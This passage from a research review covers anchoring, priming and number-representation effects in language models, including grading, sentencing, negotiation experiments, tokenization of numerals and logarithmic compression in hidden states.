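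| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
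| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two of them only barely. The last two changes in acceptance are within the range expected by chance.

Llama 3.2 3B's scores fell more than three times as much as Gemma 2 9B's, but its acceptance fell only about half as much. The cutoff of 4 has the same role here as the lamp's price, so the drop in acceptance depends on how many scores started just above the cutoff. Gemma presumably had more of them.

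The earlier score explains at most part of the drop. Calling a text a revision suggests that someone has already found fault with it, and a grader may mark it down for that reason alone. The second condition measures this effect. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the mean score was 5.00 with no information, 4.80 with the revision wording and 4.36 with the full block. The wording therefore accounts for 0.20 of the total drop of 0.64. The other 0.44 can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the full block also added the attempt number. Separating the effects of the score and the attempt number would take a fourth condition with an attempt number and no score.

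Comparing prompts that differ only in the earlier score isolates the number's effect. On one summary, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told the model to disregard earlier evaluations, that slope fell to about zero. The rest of the block still had an effect, since the full block lowered the mean grade by 0.46 with this warning and by 0.43 without it.

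In the same test, the size of the shift was a poor guide to whether the decision changed. The mean grade fell from 4.25 to 3.82 without the warning, crossing the cutoff, but with the warning it fell slightly further, from 4.50 to 4.04, and stayed above the cutoff. The effect was larger when the model had to analyse the text step by step, with a slope of 0.51 and a drop of 0.63.

On the creative text, the first digit of GPT-4.1's grade changed from mostly 5 to almost always 4, whichever of four earlier scores the prompt contained. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the block matters more than the size of the number. But the first digit stays the same when a grade changes from 4.2 to 4.5, and the slope on the summary shows that the size can matter too. The earlier scores were also all below 4, so the experiment didn't test whether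 a high earlier score would raise a grade.

In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories, with and without a wrong label that the prompt presented as an earlier verdict. The wrong label lowered its accuracy on 219 messages from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had sorted correctly without the label, it switched 17 to the planted label. If the rule holds here, those should be the messages on which the model was least confident, which could be checked against its label probabilities. When the prompt included a warning to disregard the earlier verdict, accuracy was 74% with and without the wrong label. The warning thus helped with these labels but not with the overall drop in the summary's grade.

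### Good or poor documents earlier in a batch

A model's judgment can also shift when the prompt contains no earlier score. Some search engine developers use language models to grade many documents at once for relevance to a query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether the first documents in such a batch affect the grades of later ones, an effect they call threshold priming.

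The experiment used passages that human assessors had already graded from 0 to 3, arranged in pairs of batches. One batch in each pair opened with four or eight irrelevant passages (grade 0), and the other opened with four or eight highly relevant passages (grade 3). The same four or eight passages of middling relevance (grade 2) followed in both batches. The experiment covered ten queries, with 20 pairs of batches for each.

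GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the later passages lower grades after a good opening than after a poor one, at every batch length. In the shortest batches, GPT-4 showed a significant effect on nine of the ten queries and tended in the opposite direction on the tenth. Llama 2 70B showed the effect only in the shortest batches. In the longest ones, it graded passages slightly higher after a good opening, but that reversal may be chance, because the p-value was 0.049 and there were many comparisons. Chen and colleagues note that human assessors also grade more generously after poor documents.

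These grades moved away from the quality of the opening passages, which is the opposite of anchoring on a stated number. A model that grades a batch in order has just written a row of 0s or 3s when it reaches the later passages. If those numbers acted mainly as anchors, a row of 3s would have raised the later grades.

We can picture an anchor as moving the model's estimate and priming as moving the standard it applies. Suppose a model's impression of a passage is 1.6, and the model gives grade 2 to anything above 1.5. If several excellent passages raise that cutoff to 1.8, the same passage gets grade 1. A passage at 0.3 gets grade 0 either way. Middling passages are the ones near a cutoff, but the 2024 experiment can't confirm that clear-cut passages keep their grades, because all its later passages were middling. It also had no batch with a neutral opening, so it can't distinguish harsher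 grading after good passages from more generous grading after poor ones.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by giving models a personality. They wrote ten profiles, one high and one low for each of the Big Five personality traits. Three models graded batches in eight set-ups that differed in length and in the relevance of the later passages. The table shows the number of set-ups in which a profile produced a smaller gap between the two openings than the model's default prompt did.

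| Profile | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low openness | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High neuroticism | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No profile was best for all three models. A profile that did nothing would beat the default in about four of eight set-ups by chance, and these counts do not show how large the reductions were. For Llama 3 8B, opposite profiles both helped, which suggests that any extra instruction might help as much as a particular trait. The researchers also didn't test whether the grades became more accurate. Less priming doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming.

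### Dice before a sentence

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the same shoplifting case 5,500 times and asked for a sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Before presenting the case, they told Jev that someone had tossed two dice and gave the total. They calculated the implied sentence as the average of the answers on the scale, weighted by their probabilities.

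The implied sentence was 6.25 months after a dice total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. The difference of 0.30 months (95% interval 0.29 to 0.32) is small but far too consistent to be chance, and corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.05. The sentence fell between totals of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards, reaching 6.81 months at 12.

The experiment adapts one on legal professionals from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). Their average sentence was 5.28 months after a dice total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9, an index of 0.42. Jev's index is about an eighth of that, but the two tests differ in ways that favour a larger effect in people. In the original procedure, as described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), junior lawyers threw loaded dice and wrote down the total as the prosecutor's demand in months. They judged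 whether this demand was too high, too low or right, then chose a sentence. Jev received a total with no link to the case and had no comparison to make.

The lawyers still had good reason to ignore the number, and 79% of them called it irrelevant to their decision. In an earlier study in the series, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience also gave higher sentences after a higher demand, although the instructions said it was random.

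The answer scale may have further shrunk the effect on Jev. The lawyers' sentences ranged from 1 to 12 months, while Jev's could only range from 3 to 9. Jev's confidence was also low, at most 18% on a scale where 0 is close to an even spread over the answers. An even spread gives an implied sentence of 6 months for any case, so low confidence keeps the implied sentence near 6 months. A fair comparison would present the dice total to Jev as a prosecutor's demand and use a wider scale.

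Whether a difference of 0.30 months matters depends on how the output is used. A program that rounds to whole months would turn 6.25 into 6 and 6.55 into 7, so the dice roll would add a month to the sentence. A program that only flags sentences above 8 months would flag neither. Imperatrice and colleagues give a similar example of a customer-service system that acts on its own when a probability is at least 80%. A fall from 83% to 77% sends the request to a human, even though the model's preferred answer is unchanged.

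Their test of sunk costs shows the opposite case, a large shift far from the switch point. Jev had to decide whether to invest in an unattractive project. In the classic version of the task, mentioning money already spent raised the average probability of investing from 1% to 6% or 7%, depending on the order of the answers, but Jev refused every time. A rise from 1% to 7% is about 2 logits, which would have raised a 50% probability to 88%.

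### Opening offers in a negotiation

In a negotiation, the planted number comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. Takenami and colleagues had two models bargain twice over each of 161 items from online classified ads, for up to 20 turns each time. Each side had a target price. In the baseline, the researchers gave neither side instructions about anchoring. In a second condition, they told the seller to open above its target, and in a third they also told the buyer about this tactic.

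The researchers scored each deal by a formula based on the two targets. Converted back into prices, their averages look like this, where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% the seller's:

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

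All the differences between conditions are significant for each model. Buyers that knew about the tactic paid less than those that didn't, but still more than in the baseline. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o negotiations the researchers examined, the buyer rated its satisfaction higher after paying more, possibly because it had talked the seller down from a higher starting price.

The opening offer may not be the only cause of the higher final price. For one apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 in the baseline and settled at $2,150. When instructed to use anchoring, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, an index of 1.5, which a pull towards the offer can't produce. A single pair of negotiations may differ by chance, but the instruction could also have made the seller concede less in later turns. Fixing the seller's later replies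 in advance and changing only the first price would isolate the effect of the opening offer.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but one of their results is an exception. They replaced the buyer with o1 or QwQ, two models that reason at length before replying. When the seller opened high and the buyer was not informed of the tactic, reasoning made no difference for o1. The price rose by about 28 points with o1 as the buyer and 27 with GPT-4o. When the buyer was informed, the rise was 14 points with o1 and 22 with GPT-4o. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, in both cases. The price rose 18 points with QwQ and 29 with Qwen2.5 when the buyer was uninformed, and 0 and 14 points when it was informed. Both reasoning models also bargained harder in the baseline, which is a separate advantage.

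Each buyer had a random mix of the Big Five personality traits, and no trait correlated significantly with how much the high opening offer cost the buyer. The strongest correlation was 0.10. This result gives no reason to expect a personality prompt to protect a buyer. It is still compatible with the finding that personality prompts changed threshold priming, which is a different effect and was tested in different models.

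### Relevance, knowledge and consequences

The four experiments differ in whether the model had a reason to use the information and whether it could have worked out the right answer without it.

| Experiment | Was the information relevant? | Could the model know the right answer? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | Random, but the prompt presented it as a real evaluation | Partly, from the text and the criteria | Scores, acceptance and, with labels, the chosen category |
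| Threshold priming | No, since the prompt defined each grade in words | Largely, from the query and the passage | Scores |
| Dice and sentence | No | No, the case has no single correct sentence | The implied sentence |
| Negotiation | Yes, an offer is evidence of what the seller may accept | No, the buyer had a target but no limit | The agreed price |

Only the dice total was plainly irrelevant, and it changed the answer little. A buyer that raises its bid after a high offer may be making a sensible inference about the seller. A grader that relies on an earlier score may also be reasoning sensibly, since nothing in the prompt showed that the score was random, but this reliance is still a fault in a system that needs independent grades.

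Being able to check an answer did not reliably keep a planted number from influencing the models. In the earlier-score experiment, the average drop was 0.05 for code reviews but 0.34 for answers to factual questions. The drop for creative writing was 0.28, even though creative writing is no easier to verify than factual answers. The grader had to judge quality as well as truth, so knowing the facts was not enough to choose between a 4 and a 5.

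The last column depends partly on where the experiment stopped. Threshold priming changed only grades, but some of those changes would remove results from a search engine that discards everything below grade 2. In the negotiations, giving the buyer a firm limit would show when a higher price leads to a refusal. With a $2,300 limit on the apartment, the baseline deal at $2,150 would go through and the one at $2,450 would not. With a $2,500 limit, the user would get the apartment in both cases but pay $300 more in the second.

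## Checking whether the way numerals are written and split explains the flip

A choice can flip at $100 even when the prompt contains no other number to act as an anchor. The amount hardly changes from $99 to $100, but the numerals "99" and "100" share no digits. The experimenter first has to know how the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numerals to find out whether the written form causes the flip.

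### How tokenizers divide numerals

Older tokenizers had no rule for numbers and gave a token to any string that was frequent enough in a sample of text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed that GPT-3's tokenizer has a single token for "710" but not for "711". Nearly all multiples of 10 below 1,000 have their own token, so the tokenizer itself treats round numbers differently.

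Most newer tokenizers either use one token per digit or have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Qwen's models are in the first group, and Shao and colleagues also list Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B there. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are in the second group, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *TokDrift* (2025) describes the schemes of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss as similar. Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Desyatirikov obtained token counts from the company's interface that are consistent with splitting numbers into groups of three digits.

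A tokenizer that splits a numeral into groups of three digits can start from either end. Llama 3.1 starts from the left. Starting from the right puts the breaks where commas would go, and *TokEval* (2026) includes this method among its test configurations. In the table, a dot marks each break between tokens.

| Text | One token per digit | Groups of three from the left | Groups of three from the right |
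|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 1 · 9 · 9 | 199 | 199 |
| 200 | 2 · 0 · 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 999 | 9 · 9 · 9 | 999 | 999 |
| 1000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 | 100 · 0 | 1 · 000 |
| 1,000 | 1 · , · 0 · 0 · 0 | 1 · , · 000 | 1 · , · 000 |
| 12500 | 1 · 2 · 5 · 0 · 0 | 125 · 00 | 12 · 500 |

Under every splitting rule, 199 and 200 have the same number of tokens, while 1000 has one more than 999. When the tokenizer groups digits from the left, "1000" also begins with the token for 100, an amount ten times smaller. Writing it as "1,000" makes the first token "1" without changing the amount.

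Grouping digits from the left can produce what looks like a round-number effect. All amounts from 1000 to 1009 begin with the token "100", and those from 1010 to 1019 begin with "101". A model that relied mainly on the first token would change its choices in steps at multiples of 10. With commas, the first token is "1" for every amount from 1,000 to 1,999, so these steps should disappear.

The experimenter should run the tokenizer on the actual prompts, because its rule for grouping digits may not match how it splits numbers in practice. *TokEval* describes two tokenizers whose rules allowed longer groups of digits but whose vocabularies contained no number tokens other than the ten single digits.

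Splitting also matters when the model's answer is a number, as in Ansari's random picks, because "1" may be only the start of "12". *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) solves this by numbering the options in square brackets and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens up to the closing bracket. An experimenter who offers a model $1 or $10 and reads its token probabilities needs a similar end marker.

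### Amounts that separate the possible causes

The step from $99 to $100 changes several features of the numeral at once. Other pairs of neighbouring amounts change only some of them:

| Amounts | Leading digit | Number of digits | Tokens, one per digit | Tokens, groups of three from the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 and 110 | same | same | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| 199 and 200 | changes | same | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
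| 99 and 100 | changes | changes | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| 1999 and 2000 | changes | same | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 999 and 1000 | changes | changes | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 9999 and 10000 | changes | changes | 4 and 5 | 2 and 2 |

For each pair, the experimenter measures how much further the logit margin falls than the smooth trend predicts. If the experimenter can see only the model's choices, the wait at each pair has to be long enough to make the model nearly indifferent.

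In a model that splits numerals into groups of three digits, 99 and 100 are one token each, so a flip between $99 and $100 cannot come from the number of tokens. Comparing the last two rows tests the effect of token count in such a model, because both pairs add a digit but only the pair ending in 1000 adds a token. In a model with one token per digit, the digit and token counts always change together, so plain numerals cannot separate their effects.

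Whenever a number gains a digit, its leading digit also changes from 9 to 1, so the experimenter can only estimate the effect of each change by subtraction. Suppose the invented model's margin normally falls by 0.2 per dollar, but falls by 1.0 between $99 and $100 and by 0.5 between $199 and $200. The extra drops are 0.8 and 0.3. If a new leading digit accounts for 0.3 at both prices, the additional digit accounts for the other 0.5 at $100. This estimate is rough, because the leading digit rises at $200 but falls at $100, and 100 may also count as rounder than 200.

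Cacioli found the extra gap inside Llama 3 at 100 as well as at 10, although the number of tokens does not change at either point. Allowing for a gap at 100 improved the fit to the model's representations by 0.32 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.02 for a gap at 150. Neither the leading digit nor the number of digits changes at 150, so this control cannot show which of them explains the gap. A control at 200, where only the leading digit changes, could help separate them.

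### The rewriting test

In the rewriting test, the experimenter writes the same fee in several ways and checks whether the flip stays at the same amount.

| Version | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commas | $999 and $1,000 | The grouping of digits, for amounts of 1,000 or more |
| Spaced digits | $9 9 and $1 0 0 | Every digit becomes separate, whatever the tokenizer |
| Number words | ninety-nine dollars and one hundred dollars | No digits remain |

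If the flip stays at the same number whether it is written in ordinary digits, spaced digits or words, it probably doesn't depend on the digits or on how the tokenizer splits them. If it disappears only when the digits are spaced, the split is the likely cause. The digits themselves are the more likely cause if it disappears only when the number is written in words. The test cannot rule out a round-number effect, because "one hundred" is still a round number. Testing for that effect requires converting the amount to another unit, such as a different currency.

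The best evidence that how digits are grouped can matter comes from arithmetic. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, after showing it eight worked examples. Adding commas to the numbers raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not help, so the gain came from the change in grouping.

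In their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping digits from the left splits the two numbers into 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, and the answer into 118 · 315 · 36. The groups in the answer therefore don't line up with those in the question. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 was right only 8% of the time without separators. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth, which begins the second token, wrong. These models are from 2023, and the effect was much weaker in one later version of GPT-4.

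With an open model, the experimenter can change the tokens without changing the text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits into tokens from the right instead of the left. An experimenter could test a flip precisely in the same way, by giving the model "$100" as the tokens 1, 0 and 0 instead of 100, splitting all the other fees likewise, and seeing whether the flip moves. This doesn't work with Qwen, which has no tokens for numbers longer than one digit.

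Splitting text in an unusual way can itself lower a model's performance. When Zheng and colleagues split whole prompts into single characters, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks and Qwen2.5 7B kept 91%. A test of fees should therefore split only the numerals in an unusual way.

Unusual formats also reduce accuracy. For *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in six national formats. In their regression, swapping the comma and the full stop, so that 922,436.38 became 922.436,38, cut the odds of a correct answer by about 90%. The way the number is split can't explain this drop in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which divide both versions into the same groups of digits. The two marks are ambiguous, and a model may read 922.436 as a number slightly above 922. Splitting had a smaller effect: each additional token per digit cut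 the odds by about 40%.

A rewritten prompt may change a model's choices because the format is unfamiliar. Since this may change the overall acceptance rate, the experimenter should rewrite every fee and look at where the flip falls instead.

How a numeral is split may also matter less for comparing amounts than for long sums. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found the same general patterns when Qwen3 and Olmo 3 compared measurements, even though Qwen3 uses one token per digit and Olmo 3 mostly uses groups of three digits.

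### Numbers that look alike

A model may also treat numbers as similar because they share digits. The usual measure of this is edit distance, the fewest characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The edit distance is 1 between 100 and 200, but 3 between 199 and 200.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model rated all pairs of integers from 0 to 999 in both orders, about a million ratings per model, at temperature 0.

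The researchers then tested how well two distances predicted the ratings. One was edit distance. The other was based on logarithms:

d(x, y) = 1 − e^(−|ln x − ln y|)

This equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, apart from a tiny correction that allows for zero. The distance between 100 and 200 is therefore 0.5, the same as between 400 and 800. After converting both distances into similarities, Marjieh and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

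rated similarity = α + β × (edit similarity) + γ × (logarithmic similarity)

They repeated the experiment with each number marked as int(), programmers' notation for a whole number, or str(), the notation for text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the regression explains, averaged over the models. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Prompt | Both distances | Logarithmic only | Edit only | Added by edit distance |
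|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.726 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.118 |
| int() | 0.722 | 0.646 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| str() | 0.621 | 0.411 | 0.310 | 0.210 |

Size explains most of the variation. For plain numbers, edit distance explains 21% on its own and adds about 12 percentage points to what size explains. The two overlap because numbers that are far apart often differ in more digits. Marking the numbers as int() reduced edit distance's added contribution by about a third.

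Edit distance mattered more when Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4. For Llama 3.1 70B, the R² for edit distance alone rose from 0.11 to 0.37, while the R² for logarithmic distance alone fell from 0.78 to 0.34. The researchers tested other bases because a model that relies on edit distance should still do so in unfamiliar notation. But base 4 makes numerals longer. For example, 999 becomes 33213, which Llama 3.1 splits into two tokens, so splitting may have contributed to the change.

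### The test-tube choice

To test decisions as well as similarity ratings, Marjieh and colleagues gave the models a practical choice. In one prompt, the user needs a compound at about 785 parts per million (ppm) and has two test tubes, one with 685 ppm and one with 791. The model has to choose the closer concentration. The right answer is 791, which is 6 ppm away, but 685 shares two digits with 785.

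Each wrong option had a first digit one lower than the target's, with the other digits the same. The right options kept the target's first digit and replaced the rest. There were 6,474 such problems with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers. Each problem was given in both orders, and the error rates are averages over the two.

| Model | Errors, three digits | Errors, five digits |
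|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the six models for both lengths, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest. Splitting can't explain Llama's three-digit errors, because its tokenizer has a separate token for each number up to 999. The tokens for 785 and 685 have no part in common, so the model must have learned during training which digits they contain. Marjieh and colleagues state that all six models use single tokens for numbers up to 999. That is doubtful for Mixtral, since Singh and Strouse list Mistral, a model from the same developer, as using one token per digit, but this doesn't affect the conclusion about Llama.

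Splitting may contribute to the five-digit errors. In another of their examples, the target is 22565 and the options are 12565 and 28743. Llama 3.1 splits the target as 225 · 65 and the wrong option as 125 · 65, so the two share a whole token. But the longer numbers also make the wrong option look relatively more similar to the target, because the right option now differs from it in four digits instead of two, while the wrong one still differs in only one. Giving Llama the same five-digit numbers split into single digits would show how much of the increase in errors comes from the split.

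The errors are also weaker evidence of a bias towards similar strings than they appear. A model that picked at random would be wrong half the time, so Llama 3.1 8B's error rate of 47% could mean that it often failed to compare the numbers at all. Some of the problems were hard. The rules allow a target of 399 with options of 299 and 314, where the right answer is closer by only 15 ppm.

A control would replace 685 with 694, which is slightly closer to 785 but shares no digit with it. If Llama chose 694 less often than 685, the digits that 685 shares with 785 would be the likely reason.

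In the appointment example, edit distance can only matter if the model compares the fee with another number, either in the prompt or in its reasoning. If the last appointment cost $185, a model with this bias might treat $285 as more similar to $185 than $179 is. If the prompt contains only one number and the model answers immediately, edit distance cannot explain a flip at $100.

### Digits in other kinds of model

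Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program, such as a search engine, can compare texts. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tests 24 of them on measurements. In both models it examines closely, "2.5 liters" is more similar to "7.5 liters" than to "3 liters".

They also compared 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed the text more closely than the numerical difference. For pairs of whole numbers, edit distance was the better predictor in all 24. But they used plain differences, and a logarithmic distance might have predicted similarity better, as it did for Marjieh and colleagues.

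Opitz and Michail measured edit distance in both tokens and characters. In 14 of the 17 models where the two measures gave different results, character distance predicted similarity better across all pairs. This suggests that shared digits matter more than shared tokens. These models don't make choices, so the finding applies directly to a decision only when a system uses them to select what the deciding model reads.

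A digit can influence a choice that has nothing to do with numbers. While looking for hidden watermarks in generated text, Desyatirikov had Qwen3-8B copy a 40-digit number and then choose one of four words. Only the last digit of the number varied. Without a watermark, the average probability of one word varied by 0.59 depending on that digit. The last of 40 digits barely changes a number's size, so the model was responding to the digit itself.

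Marjieh and colleagues left reasoning models to future work, and no study of the test-tube choice in such models seems to have appeared since. Writing out intermediate steps may help. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 first repeat each addition with commas, it did nearly as well as when the question already contained them. A model that writes "785 − 685 = 100" and "791 − 785 = 6" only has to compare 100 with 6. Yang and Wang's engineering problems suggest that the best current models can respond to size alone. But those problems required a calculation, and a model asked about a fee may answer without one. Running the test-tube problems on one model with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning reduces the errors.

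## Checking whether compressed number representations explain the flip

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Later layers have access to an amount only through these hidden states, so any distortion in them could affect the model's choice, however the tokenizer splits the numeral. Most research on such distortions concerns logarithmic compression.

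### Weber's law

The idea comes from research on human perception. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people notice between two stimuli is a constant share of their size:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 100 from 120 or 10 from 12, and can't tell 100 from 110.

A log-compressed representation would produce this pattern, because distances in it depend only on ratios. If the distance between x and y is ln y − ln x, then 10 and 20 are 0.69 apart, as are 100 and 200, while 99 and 100 are 0.010 apart.

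*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that models acquire a compressed code from how often different numbers appear in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of each whole number n up to 1,000 was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. When small numbers are far more common, a system benefits from representing them more finely. This evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with a different mix of numbers.

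### What compression predicts for choices

Suppose a model decides whether its user should wait in return for a payment x, and its logit margin for accepting depends on the logarithm of x:

m = b ln(x / s)

Here s is the switch point, and b sets the steepness. The odds of accepting are then:

P / (1 − P) = (x / s)^b

With s = $100 and b = 2, the odds of accepting are (x/100)². The model accepts 10% of the time at about $33, where the odds are 1 to 9, and 90% of the time at $300, where they are 9 to 1. The payment therefore has to rise ninefold to move acceptance from 10% to 90%. For any b, the factor is 81^(1/b).

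The same curve can look abrupt or gradual depending on which amounts an experimenter tests. Suppose acceptance is 1% at $10, 50% at $100 and 99% at $1,000. Testing only those amounts makes the rise look abrupt, but testing every dollar from $90 to $110 shows a gradual rise from 45% to 55%, with the step from $99 to $100 adding half a percentage point.

At temperature 0.1, the range between 10% and 90% narrows to about $90 to $112. Under greedy decoding, the choice flips at s, which need not be a round number.

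The formula also predicts less sensitivity to a fixed dollar difference when the amounts are large. An extra $10 adds 0.19 to the log odds at $100 but only 0.02 at $1,000. If a longer wait raised the switch point to $1,000, the probability would rise from 10% at $333 to 90% at $3,000.

A choice curve that follows ln x does not show that the hidden states are compressed, because a model with evenly spaced hidden states could make the same choices if it valued each extra unit less than the one before. Economists often assume this about money and commonly express it with a logarithm. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted logarithmic utility curves to models' preferences over different quantities of goods to work out how much of one good the models would exchange for another.

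Compression also doesn't force a choice to follow ln x, because later layers can undo it. Buchanan and Foster fitted models' investment choices with a formula that used percentages and their squares, without logarithms, and it still explained most of the variation in the open models' margins. They did not fit a logarithmic version, which might have done even better.

### Looking for compression in hidden states

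Researchers mainly use three methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits a regression that predicts the number, or its logarithm, from the hidden state | Whether a weighted sum can recover the number | How the hidden states as a whole are spaced |
| Principal components | Finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most, without using the numbers' values | Order and spacing along those directions | Information in other directions |
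| Similarity matrix | Measures the distance between every pair of hidden states and compares it with \|x − y\| or \|ln x − ln y\| | Which spacing fits better overall | The exact form of the code, and jumps between numbers not tested |

None of the three shows that the model uses what they find. To show this, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

### Logarithmic or linear

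Some of the evidence for compression comes from principal component analysis. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models prompts that repeated several numbers in the form "57=57" and ended with a new number and an equals sign. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from groups around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. The researchers located each group along the first principal component and measured how the gaps between neighbouring groups changed.

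They summarised the result as a scaling index. The index is 1 for a logarithmic code, in which every tenfold increase covers the same distance. It would be 10 for evenly spaced numbers, because each tenfold increase would cover ten times the distance of the previous one. They also used partial least squares, a supervised method that looks for directions that track the numbers' actual values.

| Model | Index, principal component | Index, supervised method |
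|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With the first method, the spacing between numbers is much closer to logarithmic than to even in all six models, although the index for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers were poorly ordered. Mistral's spacing looks almost perfectly logarithmic with the first method, but with the supervised method the gaps seem to widen as the numbers grow, though that result is very uncertain. The supervised method favours directions in which the spacing resembles the raw values, so it can hide compression present in the hidden states as a whole.

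Each group of numbers in the experiment has, on average, about one more digit than the group before, so a model that only counted digits would also get an index of 1. This weakness matters for flips at $100, where the price gains a digit. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran a control with random strings of letters, and in Pythia and Mistral these also lined up roughly by length, with indices of 0.53 and 0.60. The main component explained less of the variation for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%), which suggests that length is only part of the explanation.

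*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) hardly disagrees with the previous paper, despite its title. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as the models read additions of numbers with two to ten digits. The probes predicted log₂ x instead of x because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable regression. "Linearly" therefore describes how the probe reads the hidden state, not how the numbers are spaced, and a logarithmic number line would give the same result.

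Zhu and colleagues also found limits to this code, as their probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time at every layer. In the first layer, the probes' predictions mostly reflected the number of digits. They became more accurate towards the middle of the network.

A fitted estimate of a number's magnitude can be too coarse to distinguish nearby amounts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) recovered logarithmic magnitude from Mistral 7B with a median error of 2.3% on simple prompts and 19% on scientific papers. When they used such predictions to compare two numbers less than about 15% apart, such as $99 and $100, they did no better than chance.

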